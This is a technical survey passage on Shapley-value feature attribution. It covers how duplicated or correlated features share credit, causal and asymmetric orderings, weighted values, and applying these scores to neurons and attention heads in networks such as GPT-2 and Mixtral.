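*Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024) shows that a harmless change in how a lender records its data can produce the difference. The paper's scoring model uses three features, which are the number of payments overdue by less than three months, the number overdue by more than three months, and income. One applicant has values of 0, 40 and 20 on these features, and the baseline is all zeros. Either the 40 long delays or the income figure alone is enough to move the score from almost 0 to almost 1, so each gets a credit of about 1/2.

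The lender could instead record the total number of late payments and the number of long delays, both 40 for this applicant. The information and the scores stay the same, but now any one of the three features is enough, so each gets about 1/3. The summed Shapley credit for late payments rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If late payments are treated as a single player, their credit is 1/2 under both encodings. Chen and colleagues prove that this invariance holds for every invertible re-encoding of a block.

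Kępczyński and Skibski (2026), in *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games*, add a third way to assess a set of players. Remove its members one at a time, and add up the Shapley value that each has just before its removal. They prove that the order of removal makes no difference. In the running example, A1 has 1/6 when it leaves, and A2 then has 1/2 in the remaining two-player game. The copies' total can therefore take three values:

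| Method | Total for A1 and A2 |
|---|---|
| Add their Shapley credits | 1/3 |
| Merge them into one player | 1/2 |
| Remove them one after the other | 2/3 |

Kępczyński and Skibski prefer sequential removal because it distinguishes cases that the other two methods score equally. Suppose players 1 and 2 together produce one unit, and players 3 and 4 together produce another. Adding credits and merging both give {1, 2} and {1, 3} a total of 1. Sequential removal gives {1, 2} only 1/2, because removing both players destroys one unit, but gives {1, 3} a total of 1, because removing them destroys both units. This makes it a reasonable way to rank sets by the damage their removal would cause. It is less suitable for dividing credit among features. As A is copied more often, its total for A rises towards 1, and so does its total for a block containing only B, which equals B's Shapley credit.

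### Who declares the blocks

The Owen value requires a list of blocks, which the game does not provide. Sometimes data preparation determines the blocks. For example, one-hot encoding turns a categorical variable into several columns of zeros and ones, which form an obvious block.

Near-copies are harder because no level of similarity marks where two features become one piece of information. In the running example, B's credit is 2/3 if A1 and A2 are in separate blocks and 1/2 if they share one. A rule such as "combine features with a correlation above 0.9" would therefore move a sixth of the total credit when a measured correlation crossed 0.9, even if the model had not changed. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) warn in *Dimensions of Power* that changing the blocks changes the game between them, so scores computed with different blocks are not directly comparable. An analyst who is unsure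 about a near-copy can at least report the credits under both groupings.

Correlation may be the wrong criterion. Players i and j are copies in a game if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) = v(S ∪ {i, j}) for every coalition S that contains neither. Two identical columns can fail this test, as A1 and A2 do in the model that averages them. If a model ignores one of two identical columns, the columns are copies under the conditional definition of worth but not under the marginal one.

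*Shapley Sets* (2023) derives blocks from the function instead of requiring them to be declared. It puts features in the same set if their effects cannot be separated, and gives each set its joint credit. In the running example, though, A1, A2 and B all interact, so the method would put them in one set with a credit of 1 and would not show how A compares with B.

A single level of blocks may also be too coarse. Suppose A and another feature C belong to the same sensor, and the output requires both. If the analyst puts the sensor's features in one block and then copies A inside it, the three players divide the block's total as in the original problem, so A1 and A2 together get 1/3 and C gets 2/3. To keep the copying from changing C's share, the analyst has to put A1 and A2 in a smaller block inside the sensor's block.

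*ShapBPT* (2026) extends the Owen value to such hierarchies and uses it to attribute image classifications to nested regions. Blocks also reduce computation. For six players in the blocks {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5} and {6}, player 1's Owen value averages 8 marginal contributions, compared with 32 for the Shapley value. But each level of the hierarchy involves another judgement about which parts belong together, and a different hierarchy can give different credits.

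### Contribution and whether a feature could be dropped

Each copy of A contributes to the output, but the user could delete either one without loss. The usual test of whether a feature could be dropped is its leave-one-out score, v(N) − v(N \ {i}), which is 0 for each copy and 1 for B in the running example. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (You, 2026) makes the same point about collections of models. Two identical models each receive a Shapley credit of 1/2, although the operator could retire either one. The paper concludes that Shapley values are suited to sharing rewards but cannot detect redundancy.

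Correlation causes a similar problem in feature selection. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) notes that if worth measures predictive performance, a feature is certain to get zero credit only if it is independent of both the target and all other features. An irrelevant feature correlated with a relevant one may therefore receive credit.

*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) adapts the Shapley calculation to find redundant features by taking each feature's smallest marginal contribution over all orders instead of the average. In its example, X1 influences X2, X2 influences X3, and X3 influences the outcome, with random noise added at each step. The Shapley values are 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6, even though X1 and X2 add nothing once X3 is known. The smallest contributions are 0, 0 and 1, so the method correctly identifies X3 as the only feature that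 isn't redundant.

This works if a feature that adds nothing to some coalition also adds nothing to any larger one, a condition Zheng and Raskutti call null monotonicity. They prove that the condition holds for predictive performance if the outcome does not influence the features and the data contain no independences beyond those implied by the causal graph.

The running example violates null monotonicity, because B adds nothing alone but is indispensable once a copy of A is present. MinShap would give B a score of 0 and wrongly mark it as redundant. Zheng and Raskutti also propose using MinShap on the internal components of neural networks, but acknowledge that strong interactions or redundancy among those components may violate null monotonicity.

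They tested MinShap on simulated data with 20 features and four kinds of relationship to the outcome. Each of the 100 simulations per relationship had 3,000 samples, and the method used 50 random orders. MinShap was more accurate overall than three standard selection methods, including leave-one-out. It also chose more consistent sets of features than leave-one-out did. The average overlap between the sets chosen in different simulations, on a scale from 0 to 1, was as follows:

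| Relationship | MinShap | Leave-one-out | Leave-one-out with repeated subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear terms with interactions | 0.98 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Non-linear | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Interactions that switch on and off | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Logistic | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.93 |

Most of the difference disappeared when leave-one-out was run on many subsamples and the features it selected most often were kept, but this took much longer. With smaller samples, MinShap missed more of the relevant features when it took the minimum over more orders.

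None of these simulations contained exact copies. When A1 and A2 are exact copies, MinShap and leave-one-out both give them a score of 0, and a user who deletes every feature with a score of 0 loses A's information altogether. Because each copy is dispensable only while the other remains, the safe procedure is to delete one feature and recompute the scores before considering the next.

### Should copies share credit?

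The main complaint about sharing credit is that important information can look unimportant if it appears in many columns. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) prove a simple version of this in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, extending the earlier example of two features that always agree. If m features carry the same information and the model uses only one of them, the conditional definition gives each 1/m of the credit. The total is preserved, unlike in the example with B, but no single column's credit reflects how much the information matters.

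They also added exact copies of 20 features to a malware detector's inputs. The originals' summed attribution fell by 49.5%, from 4.08 to 2.06, close to the predicted half, while the copies received 2.26. But with up to 100 added copies, the average loss stayed near 45%, where the formula predicts almost 100%. Mohseni and colleagues explain that the detector's decision trees used only a few of the copies. If so, the trees were trained with the copies present, and the results depend on which of the identical columns the trees used as well as on how the attribution rule divided the credit. With another tree-learning program, the average loss was 38%, and some originals gained credit.

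Whether this is a fault depends on what the user wants to know. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (Catav, Ernst and colleagues, 2020) contrasts an engineer who wants to know which inputs a model uses with a scientist looking for genes related to a disease. If several genes carry the same information, the scientist has reason to rank all of them highly. Measuring more genes from a suspected mechanism should not make each one look less relevant.

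In their example, the outcome occurs when f1 is present together with f2 or f3, and a coalition's worth is the information it gives about the outcome. The Shapley values are 0.65 for f1 and 0.15 each for f2 and f3. After three duplicates of f1 are added, each of its four copies gets 0.15, while f2 and f3 get 0.18 each. This reverses the ranking of individual features, although the four copies together still get about 0.59.

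Catav and colleagues propose to score each feature by its largest marginal contribution to any coalition. This gives f1 a score of 0.75 and the other two 0.25 each, however many copies there are. The scores no longer add up to the total, so the method violates efficiency. In the running example, A1, A2 and B would each score 1 in a game worth 1. Such scores may suit a scientist choosing which genes to study, but they cannot divide a prediction into parts.

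The best argument for sharing credit between duplicated features is that the obvious alternative, leave-one-out, can miss duplicated information completely. In *TempShap*, Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026) trained a forecasting model on two noisy copies of one signal and six irrelevant features. They compared the credit for the two copies with the loss in accuracy from removing both. When the copies had a correlation of 0.98, leave-one-out credited them with an average of only 50% of that loss over ten runs, while a Shapley method credited them with 104%.

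Shapley credit does not always match the joint loss this closely. Each player in that experiment was a single reading of one feature at one time. When Zhao and colleagues used whole features as players, the pair's Shapley credit was about three and a half times the joint loss.

Sharing credit also helped when the researchers deleted inputs from real forecasting models in order of importance. In 26 of 27 runs, deleting by Shapley ranking removed the inputs that mattered sooner than deleting by leave-one-out ranking. A likely reason is that leave-one-out ranks both members of a redundant pair low, so both remain after the early deletions and each still makes up for the other. But the advantage appeared when the researchers replaced deleted inputs with their averages, and disappeared when they filled them in from the remaining inputs.

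## Using a causal or temporal order to choose a value

Exact copies of a feature give the user no reason to credit one before the other. A cause and its effect can be almost as redundant to a model, but here the user may have a reason, because one of them came first. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, proposed using such knowledge to choose the distribution for a random-order value. If w(π) is the probability of the order π, the credits are

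φ_i(v) = Σ w(π) · [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)], summed over all n! orders π,

where P is again the set of players who arrive before i.

### Root causes and immediate causes

Frye and co-authors describe two ways to turn causal knowledge into a probability distribution over feature orders. The root-cause version gives equal probability to all orders in which every known cause precedes its effects, and excludes the rest. A cause then gets credit for everything it reveals about the output on its own, and an effect gets credit only for what it adds once its causes are known. The immediate-cause version puts effects first, so a cause gets credit only for what it adds once its effects are known.

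*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) discusses a model of bicycle rentals in which season influences temperature and the model uses only temperature. Suppose each degree above average adds 100 rentals, today is 10 degrees warmer than average, and days in this season are typically 6 degrees warmer than average. Under the conditional definition of worth, season alone is worth 600 rentals, temperature alone 1,000, and the two together 1,000.

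| Orders used | Season | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Season first (root cause) | 600 | 400 |
| Temperature first (immediate cause) | 0 | 1,000 |
| Both, equally often (Shapley value) | 300 | 700 |

The pair has a dividend of −600, and the three rules differ only in how they divide it between season and temperature. Under the marginal definition, however, the dividend is zero because the model ignores season, so every order gives season 0 and temperature 1,000. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) concludes that the symmetric and asymmetric versions coincide under the marginal definition. This is true of additive models like this one, but a model whose features interact has non-zero dividends under either definition, so the order still matters.

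### Two statements that need correcting

Frye and colleagues write in *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2020) that these values uniquely satisfy efficiency, linearity and the null-player axiom. Each distribution w gives a different rule, so the axioms can pick out at most a family of rules. That family also includes rules with negative weights, like the earlier one that gave a district −40 euros, unless the user adds monotonicity, as in Weber's theorem. One NeurIPS reviewer asked for a proof or citation of the uniqueness claim and pointed out that game theorists had studied the same rules for decades under other names.

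The paper also states that these rules violate symmetry unless the distribution is uniform, which is true for two or three players. With four or more, a non-uniform distribution can still give the Shapley value, such as one that picks uniformly among the even orders. This exception never arises with a causal order, because if i must precede j, then i gets none of the dividend of {i,j}, while the Shapley value would give it half.

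### The original experiments

Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They required age, sex, native country and race to come before the other eight features, which included marital status, education, relationship and occupation. Sex had a fairly small Shapley credit but the largest asymmetric credit, about 3 percentage points of accuracy. Accuracy here means the average probability that the network gives to the correct answer, not the usual share of correct predictions. Frye and colleagues explain that sex predicts several of the later features, so it is informative when it comes before them and much less so when it comes after.

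The second experiment used simulated university admissions. In the fair dataset, admission depended on test score and department, and the university admitted 62% of men and 38% of women only because more women applied to the more competitive department. In the unfair dataset, admission also depended on unrecorded referrals, which men received more often. The ordinary Shapley credit for gender was non-zero in both, so it did not distinguish the two datasets. When department had to come before gender, gender's credit was zero in the fair data and positive in the unfair data.

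This test puts an effect before its cause, the opposite of the census experiment. Frye and colleagues reverse the order because they want to know whether gender matters after accounting for department, which they treat as a permitted influence. The answer therefore depends on a prior judgement that gender may fairly affect admission through department. Another reviewer objected that the test in effect defines fairness as the absence of any link between gender and admission that the recorded variables do not mediate. The NeurIPS meta-review recommended the paper but found no clear guidance on when to use the causal order and when to reverse it.

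In the third experiment, a recurrent network detected epileptic seizures from one second of brain activity, recorded in 178 steps. When the steps were ordered by time, their credits fell about a hundredfold after the first 25 steps, while the Shapley credits varied by less than a factor of ten over the whole recording. The comparison changed the definition of worth as well as the ordering, because the Shapley credits used the marginal definition and the paper otherwise uses the conditional one.

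The credit is concentrated in the early steps because they come first in the ordering. Each recording was an arbitrary snapshot, and a seizure either lasted through all of it or was absent, so reversing time would probably concentrate the credit in the last steps instead. Each step's credit measures how much accuracy it adds to the steps before it. Frye and colleagues checked this by training separate classifiers on the first t steps for different values of t, and the classifiers' accuracy closely followed the running total of the credits. But as the first reviewer observed, someone who wants to know how well a subset of features performs could train one model on that subset.

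### When an order leaves only one value

In the paper that introduced priority sweeping, Lee and colleagues state the principle behind a causal order as an axiom. If a coalition T contains every cause of each of its members, then only the members with no effects in T may receive credit in the unanimity game u_T. Together with linearity, efficiency, the null-player axiom and monotonicity, this axiom yields exactly the random-order values whose orders all put causes before effects.

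If the causal order is complete, as with time steps, only one arrival order is consistent with it, so the value is unique. No two features are interchangeable, so symmetry does not constrain the value. The causal order fixes every free parameter by giving each coalition's dividend to the member that comes last in the order.

A partial order usually leaves a choice. In the admissions example, department (D) has to precede gender (G), but test score (T) may come anywhere. That allows three orders, and there are several natural ways to draw from them:

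| Procedure | D, G, T | D, T, G | T, D, G | D's share of the dividend of {D,T} | G's share of the dividend of {G,T} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All compatible orders equally likely | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| From the first place on, pick at random among the features allowed next | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| The same, from the last place backwards | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Keep D and G together and shuffle the pair with T | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

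All four procedures respect the causal order. Frye and colleagues use the first. Lee and colleagues need a separate axiom to obtain the first procedure, and that axiom requires a uniform distribution over compatible orders when no player has priority for other reasons. The choice of procedure affects how much credit gender gets in the unfair data, but gender gets zero in the fair data under all four because it adds nothing in any order once department is known.

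The census example falls between these two cases. If the user treats the four early features as interchangeable with each other, and the eight later ones likewise, there are 4 × 8 = 32 free parameters, one for each combination of 1 to 4 early features and 1 to 8 later ones. Each parameter is the share of a coalition's dividend that goes to its early features. Requiring every early feature to precede every later one sets all 32 shares to zero, and symmetry within each set then determines how the dividends are split among individual features.

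*Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (Zheng, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives the resulting formula for any number of ordered classes, applied to training examples instead of features. Each player gets its Shapley value in the game played among members of its own class, with all earlier classes already present. The values in a class add up to the worth that the class adds to the earlier ones. For the census model, this calculation needs 271 worths, compared with 4,096 for the Shapley value.

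The formula also offers one way to handle copies, provided the user knows which is the original. If a data broker duplicates a whole dataset and the trained model stays the same, the Shapley value gives the broker's copies half of the total. If the user puts the originals in an earlier class, the copies get a total of zero.

The choice of causal graph can matter as much as the choice of distribution. Lee and his co-authors repeated the census analysis with a more detailed graph that added relations such as education before occupation, and the credits changed noticeably even though the game was the same. They then altered the detailed graph one arrow at a time. Most changes moved the list of credits by less than 5% of its overall size, but a few had a much larger effect. A user can run the same test to find which causal claims need the most careful checking.

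The user can also check how much credits can still vary under a partial order by rerunning the earlier linear program with the added condition that q(i,S), the probability that i's arrival completes S, is zero whenever S lacks a known cause of i. The smallest and largest credits then bound those given by every random-order value that respects the causal order.

### Computing the credits

Restricting the orders can make an attribution easier to compute. *Beyond Shapley* (Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola, 2026) proves this for Naive Bayes distributions, in which one root feature influences all the others, and the others are independent of each other once the root is known. Under the conditional definition, exact Shapley values are #P-hard to compute for such data, even if the model uses only one feature, so a fast general method would also solve counting problems that nobody expects to be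 solvable quickly.

The root-cause version avoids the difficulty because the root always arrives first, so its credit is its worth on its own. Once the root's value is fixed, the remaining features are independent, and their credits are ordinary Shapley values for independent features, which known algorithms compute in polynomial time for decision trees. The result assumes that the arrows of the Naive Bayes network are also the causal arrows. Companeetz and colleagues warn that a network can describe the data well without describing their causes.

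For other graphs, they group the compatible orders by which features come before a given feature. The feature's marginal contribution depends only on that set of predecessors, so each group needs only one calculation. In a modified version of Child, a standard medical network, 7.41 × 10^11 orders reduced to about 2,003 groups per feature, and finding all the groups took less than a second. The exact algorithm works for causal graphs shaped like a tree with a single root, and it slows down as the number of branches grows. If a root has 20 direct effects and nothing else, each effect has 2^19 possible sets of predecessors, and the problem stays manageable only because the effects are independent.

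When there are too many groups, the user can sample orders. On Child, 1,000 sampled orders gave an average relative error of about 8%, with the largest relative errors on credits close to zero. Dense graphs remain difficult because sampling orders and estimating conditional averages both take more computation. The R package shapr implements asymmetric Shapley values for several definitions of worth.

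### Weights instead of an order

A user may believe that some features deserve more of a shared dividend without wanting to deny the others any share. Shapley covered this case in his 1953 thesis by giving each player a positive weight, and Kalai and Samet (1987), in *On weighted Shapley values*, characterised the resulting rules. If player i has weight λ_i, it receives the fraction

λ_i / Σ λ_j, summed over all members j of R,

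of the dividend of R. We can get the same credits from random orders by filling the places from last to first, each time choosing among the remaining players with probabilities proportional to their weights.

Kalai and Samet also allow ordered classes, in which only the members of R from the latest class present share R's dividend. The census rule is therefore a weighted Shapley value with equal weights and two classes.

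In place of symmetry, Kalai and Samet's characterisation uses an axiom about partners. A set of players are partners in a game if no proper subset of them adds anything to a coalition of outsiders. The axiom requires partners to divide their joint credit in the same proportions as they would divide the dividend of a unanimity game among themselves. This links the shares in different coalitions and removes most of the freedom to choose them. Without either axiom, twelve features leave 20,481 free parameters, while twelve positive weights leave 11, because multiplying all the weights by the same number changes nothing. Kalai and Samet say that the axioms do not single out particular weights. They suggest that in economics the weights might come from bargaining ability, patience or the number of people a player represents.

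Weights cannot express every partial order. In the admissions example with all three orders equally likely, department and test score are partners in the unanimity game of all three features. Department gets 0 and test score gets 1/3 in that game, but they get 1/3 and 2/3 in the unanimity game of department and test score alone. The axiom fails because these proportions differ. A weighted value can respect the order only by also fixing whether test score comes before gender or after department, which adds a causal claim that is not in the original order.

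A larger weight does not always mean more credit, either. Guillermo Owen made this point in 1968, and Haeringer (1998), in *A New Weight Scheme for the Shapley Value*, illustrates it with a game in which single players are worth 0, the pair {1,2} is worth 12, the other two pairs are worth 6 each, and all three players together are worth 12. With equal weights, the credits are 5, 5 and 2. Tripling player 3's weight lowers its credit from 2 to 1.8. A heavier player tends to arrive later, when the others have often already produced most of the worth. In terms of dividends, player 3 takes a larger share of the two positive dividends it splits with one other player, but also a larger share of the −12 dividend that belongs to all three.

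Haeringer's remedy is to invert the weights whenever a dividend is negative, so that a larger weight always helps the player who has it. The resulting rule is no longer linear. In the same game, weights of 1, 2 and 3 give player 1 a credit of about −1.05, even though adding a player never lowers a coalition's worth.

Redundant features have negative dividends too, so the same reversal can occur in attribution. When Lee and his co-authors varied the weights in the census model, age, sex and race lost credit as their weights grew, while native country, relationship and occupation gained.

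### Putting causal knowledge into the game

Heskes and colleagues argue that a user can account for causes without giving up symmetry. They keep the ordinary Shapley value but redefine the worth v(S) as the average output when the features in S are set by intervention, minus the average output without intervention. In Judea Pearl's "do" notation, the first average is E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]. This captures causal direction because setting a feature changes its effects but not its causes.

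This can distinguish cases that an order alone cannot distinguish. Suppose the model uses only sleep apnoea, which is correlated with obesity. If the two conditions influence each other, intervening on obesity changes the output, so obesity should get some credit. If the correlation comes from a shared genetic cause, intervening on obesity does not change the output. The method of Frye and colleagues gives obesity the same credit in both cases, because neither condition precedes the other and the conditional definition depends only on the correlation.

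If season causes temperature, each coalition in the bicycle example has the same worth in the causal game as in the conditional one, so season's value could still be either 300 or 600. Heskes and colleagues compared the rules on two real days in 2012, one in October and one in December, both with temperatures of about 13 degrees. The marginal Shapley values attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature, the asymmetric values mostly to season, and the symmetric causal values to both features. Heskes and colleagues think people may prefer the root cause when events follow a clear sequence in time and an average over scenarios otherwise, but they did not test this with users.

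Asymmetric values also treat intermediate variables inconsistently when the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes its symptoms (*cc-Shapley*, 2026). Suppose a disease causes inflammation, which causes fever, and a model predicts the disease. If inflammation is missing from the data, fever gets all the credit. If inflammation is included, it must come before fever, and fever gets no credit if it adds no further information. If fever instead caused the disease through inflammation, adding inflammation to the data would not change fever's credit. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* gives further cases where relaxing symmetry arguably identifies the wrong root cause.

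### Keeping full symmetry as a neutral choice

The usual defence of the Shapley value for input features is that choosing any single order would be arbitrary. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) averages over all orders for this reason. The argument is strongest when the causal order is uncertain, because asymmetric values can change a lot with the assumed order even when the data would be the same under either assumption.

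Heskes and colleagues give an example with two independent features that are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model outputs 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. When the output is 1, each feature alone is worth 0 and the two together are worth 1/2, so the Shapley value gives each 1/4. If the user declares that the first feature causes the second with a strength of zero, the credits change to 0 for the first and 1/2 for the second, even though the data, the model and the game are unchanged.

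A very weak causal link causes the same jump as a strong one, and experts will often be unsure whether a weak link exists. A defender of causal orders can reply that nobody should declare a cause with no effect, and Frye and colleagues tell users to have an expert verify each causal claim, but neither rule settles what to declare when the expert is unsure.

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, remove the jump by making violations of the order unlikely instead of impossible. Each claim that i should precede j has a strength ω_ij, and the probability of an arrival order is proportional to exp(−β · V), where V is the total strength of the claims it violates. (Individual weights can be added to this.) In the example, the first feature's credit becomes

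(1/2) / (1 + exp(βω)),

which falls smoothly from 1/4 towards 0 as the claim gets stronger. The method also accepts claims that form a cycle, as happens when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

This distribution has the highest entropy of all those with the same expected violation, but β still has to be chosen. Lee, Tang and their co-authors argue that a later task can't be used to choose it, because the attribution is usually the final product. They recommend reporting the credits over a range of β.

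Full symmetry is less neutral than it looks when the user knows part of the order. In the bicycle example, half of the Shapley average comes from orderings that reveal temperature before season. Those orderings make sense for asking what the model can infer from its inputs, but they are strange for asking how the season led to the day's rentals. One of the NeurIPS reviewers raised the opposite worry about asymmetric values, that a model may rely equally on a cause and its effect, so crediting the cause would misdescribe the model. Imposing an order suits questions about how the world produced the inputs, but there is little reason to do so when asking how the model uses them.

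## Which attention heads and neurons may be exchanged

The internal parts of a neural network can also be players. They combine two structures discussed so far, since the units inside each layer are interchangeable and the layers are ordered. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies a fixed non-linear function, such as max(0, z), to the result z. A layer is a set of neurons that take the same inputs and pass their outputs on together. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, also contain attention heads, which move information from one token (a word or part of a word) to another. Each layer has several heads and adds up their outputs.

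To treat these units as players, a researcher ablates some of them, for example by setting their outputs to zero or to an average, and measures how well the network still performs. That performance is the worth of the set of units left intact.

### Relabelling the neurons of one layer

Suppose a network has one input x and two hidden neurons, h1 = max(0, x) and h2 = max(0, x − 1), and its output is max(0, 3h1 + h2 − 4). At x = 2, the neurons produce 2 and 1, and the network outputs 3. If we ablate neurons by setting them to zero, removing the second lowers the output to 2, and removing the first or both lowers it to 0. The Shapley credits are 2.5 for the first neuron and 0.5 for the second.

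Reversing the order of the neurons leaves the output the same for every input, as long as each neuron's incoming weight, constant and outgoing weight move with it. This is because the next layer adds up the neurons' contributions, and the order of the terms does not affect a sum. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) states this result for a layer of any width. If the outgoing weights stay in place while the rest move, the output at x = 2 drops from 3 to 1.

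The two files describe the same network and differ only in the order of the two neurons, so the credits should change places too. Otherwise, the explanation would depend on the order in which the software saved the neurons. This justifies including the swap in the group G, and with only two players, that swap is enough to make the Shapley value the only possible answer.

The swap does not give the two neurons equal credit, because they have different weights and play different parts in the game. Even neurons that always produce the same output can get different credits. If two neurons both produce 2 and the network adds their outputs with weights of 3 and 1, they contribute 6 and 2. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) points out that the outgoing weights of identical neurons can be redistributed without changing the network's function, as long as their sum stays the same. With weights of 2 and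 2, the neurons contribute 4 each and get equal credit. The function that a network computes therefore does not determine its neurons' credits.

### Why the exchanges stop at the layer

*On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (2026) defines the symmetry group of a simple layered network as an independent choice of permutation for each hidden layer. *Interfaces and Modules* adds that, for typical weights, no other relabelling of the neurons preserves the network's function. Two attention heads in the same layer can also be swapped if all their weights move with them.

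Heads in different layers often have weights of the same shape, so a programmer could exchange them, but each would then receive different inputs. Order matters even for simple operations, since doubling x and then adding 1 gives 2x + 1, while adding 1 and then doubling gives 2x + 2.

Experiments with whole layers confirm that order usually matters. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) rearranged the layers of networks trained on tabular data. Accuracy fell from 80.6% to 65.0% when the layers were shuffled and to 68.2% when they were reversed. The original order beat the shuffled one on 58 of 60 datasets.

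Some pairs of layers may still be close to interchangeable. *No Free Swap* (2026) compares two tests on transformers, reversing the order of two layers and replacing one layer with another. Reversing the order never disturbed the output more than replacement did, so a pair can pass the first test and fail the second. Reversal is closer to a permutation because both layers still run. But the test leaves the rest of the model intact, and a symmetry of the game would also have to hold when other parts are ablated.

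Some architectures allow fewer exchanges even within a layer. According to *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026), these include networks with certain patterns of missing connections. A user should therefore check the architecture before assuming that all units in a layer are interchangeable.

### The number of free parameters in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 heads. If the 144 heads are the players and the rest of the model stays intact, the layers are blocks of 12 interchangeable players. The block formula of Kubena and Franck then gives

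1 + (12 × 12/13 − 1) × 13^12 = 131 × 13^11 + 1,

or about 2.3 × 10^14 free parameters. This number is an inference from their theorem and the model's architecture, not a published measurement. The same reasoning gives the other counts below.

| Players in GPT-2 small | Exchanges allowed | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The 12 heads of one layer | All | 0 |
| All 144 heads | None | 1.6 × 10^45 |
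| All 144 heads | Any within a layer | 2.3 × 10^14 |
| All 144 heads | Any within a layer, and whole layers with each other | 13,520,781 |
| The 12 layers, one player each | None | 20,481 |

The parameters in the third row concern how a joint dividend is divided among heads in different layers, so they matter to the extent that later heads use the output of earlier ones.

The fourth row is hypothetical, since exchanging whole layers changes what the model computes. It shows that treating the layers as interchangeable units would still not lead to the Shapley value. To get a single answer, the user would have to allow exchanges of individual heads between layers.

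### Shapley credits across all layers

Most methods that assign Shapley credit to internal units assume full symmetry. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020), an influential early example, used the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier, as players. A filter is a unit that responds to one pattern anywhere in an image. The worth of a set of filters was the network's accuracy when the output of every filter outside the set was fixed at its average.

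With so many players, they had to estimate the credits from random orders. They saved time by ignoring contributions to networks too damaged to work, and by continuing to sample only the filters whose place in the top 100 was still uncertain. Removing the ten filters with the highest credits cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 filters at random made no difference.

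They also used negative credits to repair a network that classified faces by gender. They removed the filters that most reduced accuracy on a demographically balanced set of photographs, and accuracy for Black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9%.

In *Shapley Head Pruning*, Held and Yang (2022) treated the 144 attention heads of a multilingual language model as players and measured the worth of a set of heads by the model's accuracy on 512 examples in a given language. Removing the heads with negative credit raised accuracy on Chinese part-of-speech tagging from 50.2% to 62.6%. In a second task, one head had positive credit for Swahili and negative credit for the other 14 languages.

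They deliberately departed from the Shapley value by stopping each random order of removals once fewer than half the heads remained, so that the credits would reflect a mostly intact model. The resulting rule still treats all heads alike, but it gives up efficiency, meaning that the credits need not add up to the total.

Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, applied the same estimator to two English models, which also have 144 heads each. For each of 67 grammatical constructions, they measured how much each head helped a classifier tell which of two sentences was grammatical. Constructions that linguists consider related, such as several restrictions on forming questions, tended to have similar lists of head credits.

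The approach also works for larger components. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues studied Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 32 layers. Each layer has eight sub-networks called experts, and a routing network selects two of them for each token. They treated the 256 experts as the players and defined the worth of a set of experts as the model's performance on arithmetic, language identification or recall of capital cities. They sampled 1,000 orders, which took almost nine days on one processor.

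Removing one expert in an early layer lowered average accuracy by about 16%, from 87.8%, while removing the other seven experts in that layer had little effect. Relabelling the eight experts doesn't change the model if their routing weights move with them, but their credits are far from equal.

Removing units is a useful check on all these rankings, but it doesn't test the symmetry assumption, because another rule could also rank highest the filters or experts whose removal does the most damage while dividing the credit differently. Allowing exchanges only within a layer leaves about 9.4 × 10^31 free parameters for Mixtral's experts, by the same formula as for GPT-2.

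### Shapley credits within one layer

When all the players belong to one layer, the justified exchanges are enough to single out the Shapley value. Dixit and colleagues also studied this case, using networks that recognise handwritten digits and have a single hidden layer of up to 200 neurons. They trained some networks with a penalty on large weights, which made those networks rely on fewer neurons. Removing the 40 neurons with the highest credits reduced accuracy to chance in these networks, but only to about 50% in networks trained without the penalty.

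Even when the attribution rule is unique, its scores are only as informative as the game and the estimates behind them. In *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, Bouchaffra (2026) scores the heads of one layer at a time. For each of 500 maths problems, Bouchaffra recorded which tokens each head attended to most. The worth of a set of heads is the entropy of their joint records, which measures how much those records vary from problem to problem, not how well the model performs.

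A head's score is its own dividend plus half of each dividend it shares with one other head, which leaves out coalitions of three or more. When Bouchaffra removed the lowest-scoring 20% of heads from GPT-2, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 28.4 to 33.4. Removing the same number at random raised it to about 38. At removal rates of 12% or less, random removal sometimes did better.

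The scores are hard to interpret partly because they reverse the sign used in the paper's general formula. That formula gives a pair the dividend H_ij − H_i − H_j, where H is entropy, and this dividend is never positive. The scores use its negative, so a head scores higher for sharing information with other heads, although the Shapley formula would reduce its credit.

Second, the pair scores in BERT, another language model, are nearly identical at 6.215, which is the natural logarithm of 500 and the highest score that 500 examples can produce. Heads whose records differ on every problem will reach this ceiling whether or not they are redundant, so the scores don't support Bouchaffra's interpretation that BERT's heads are redundant.

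### Query, key and value as players

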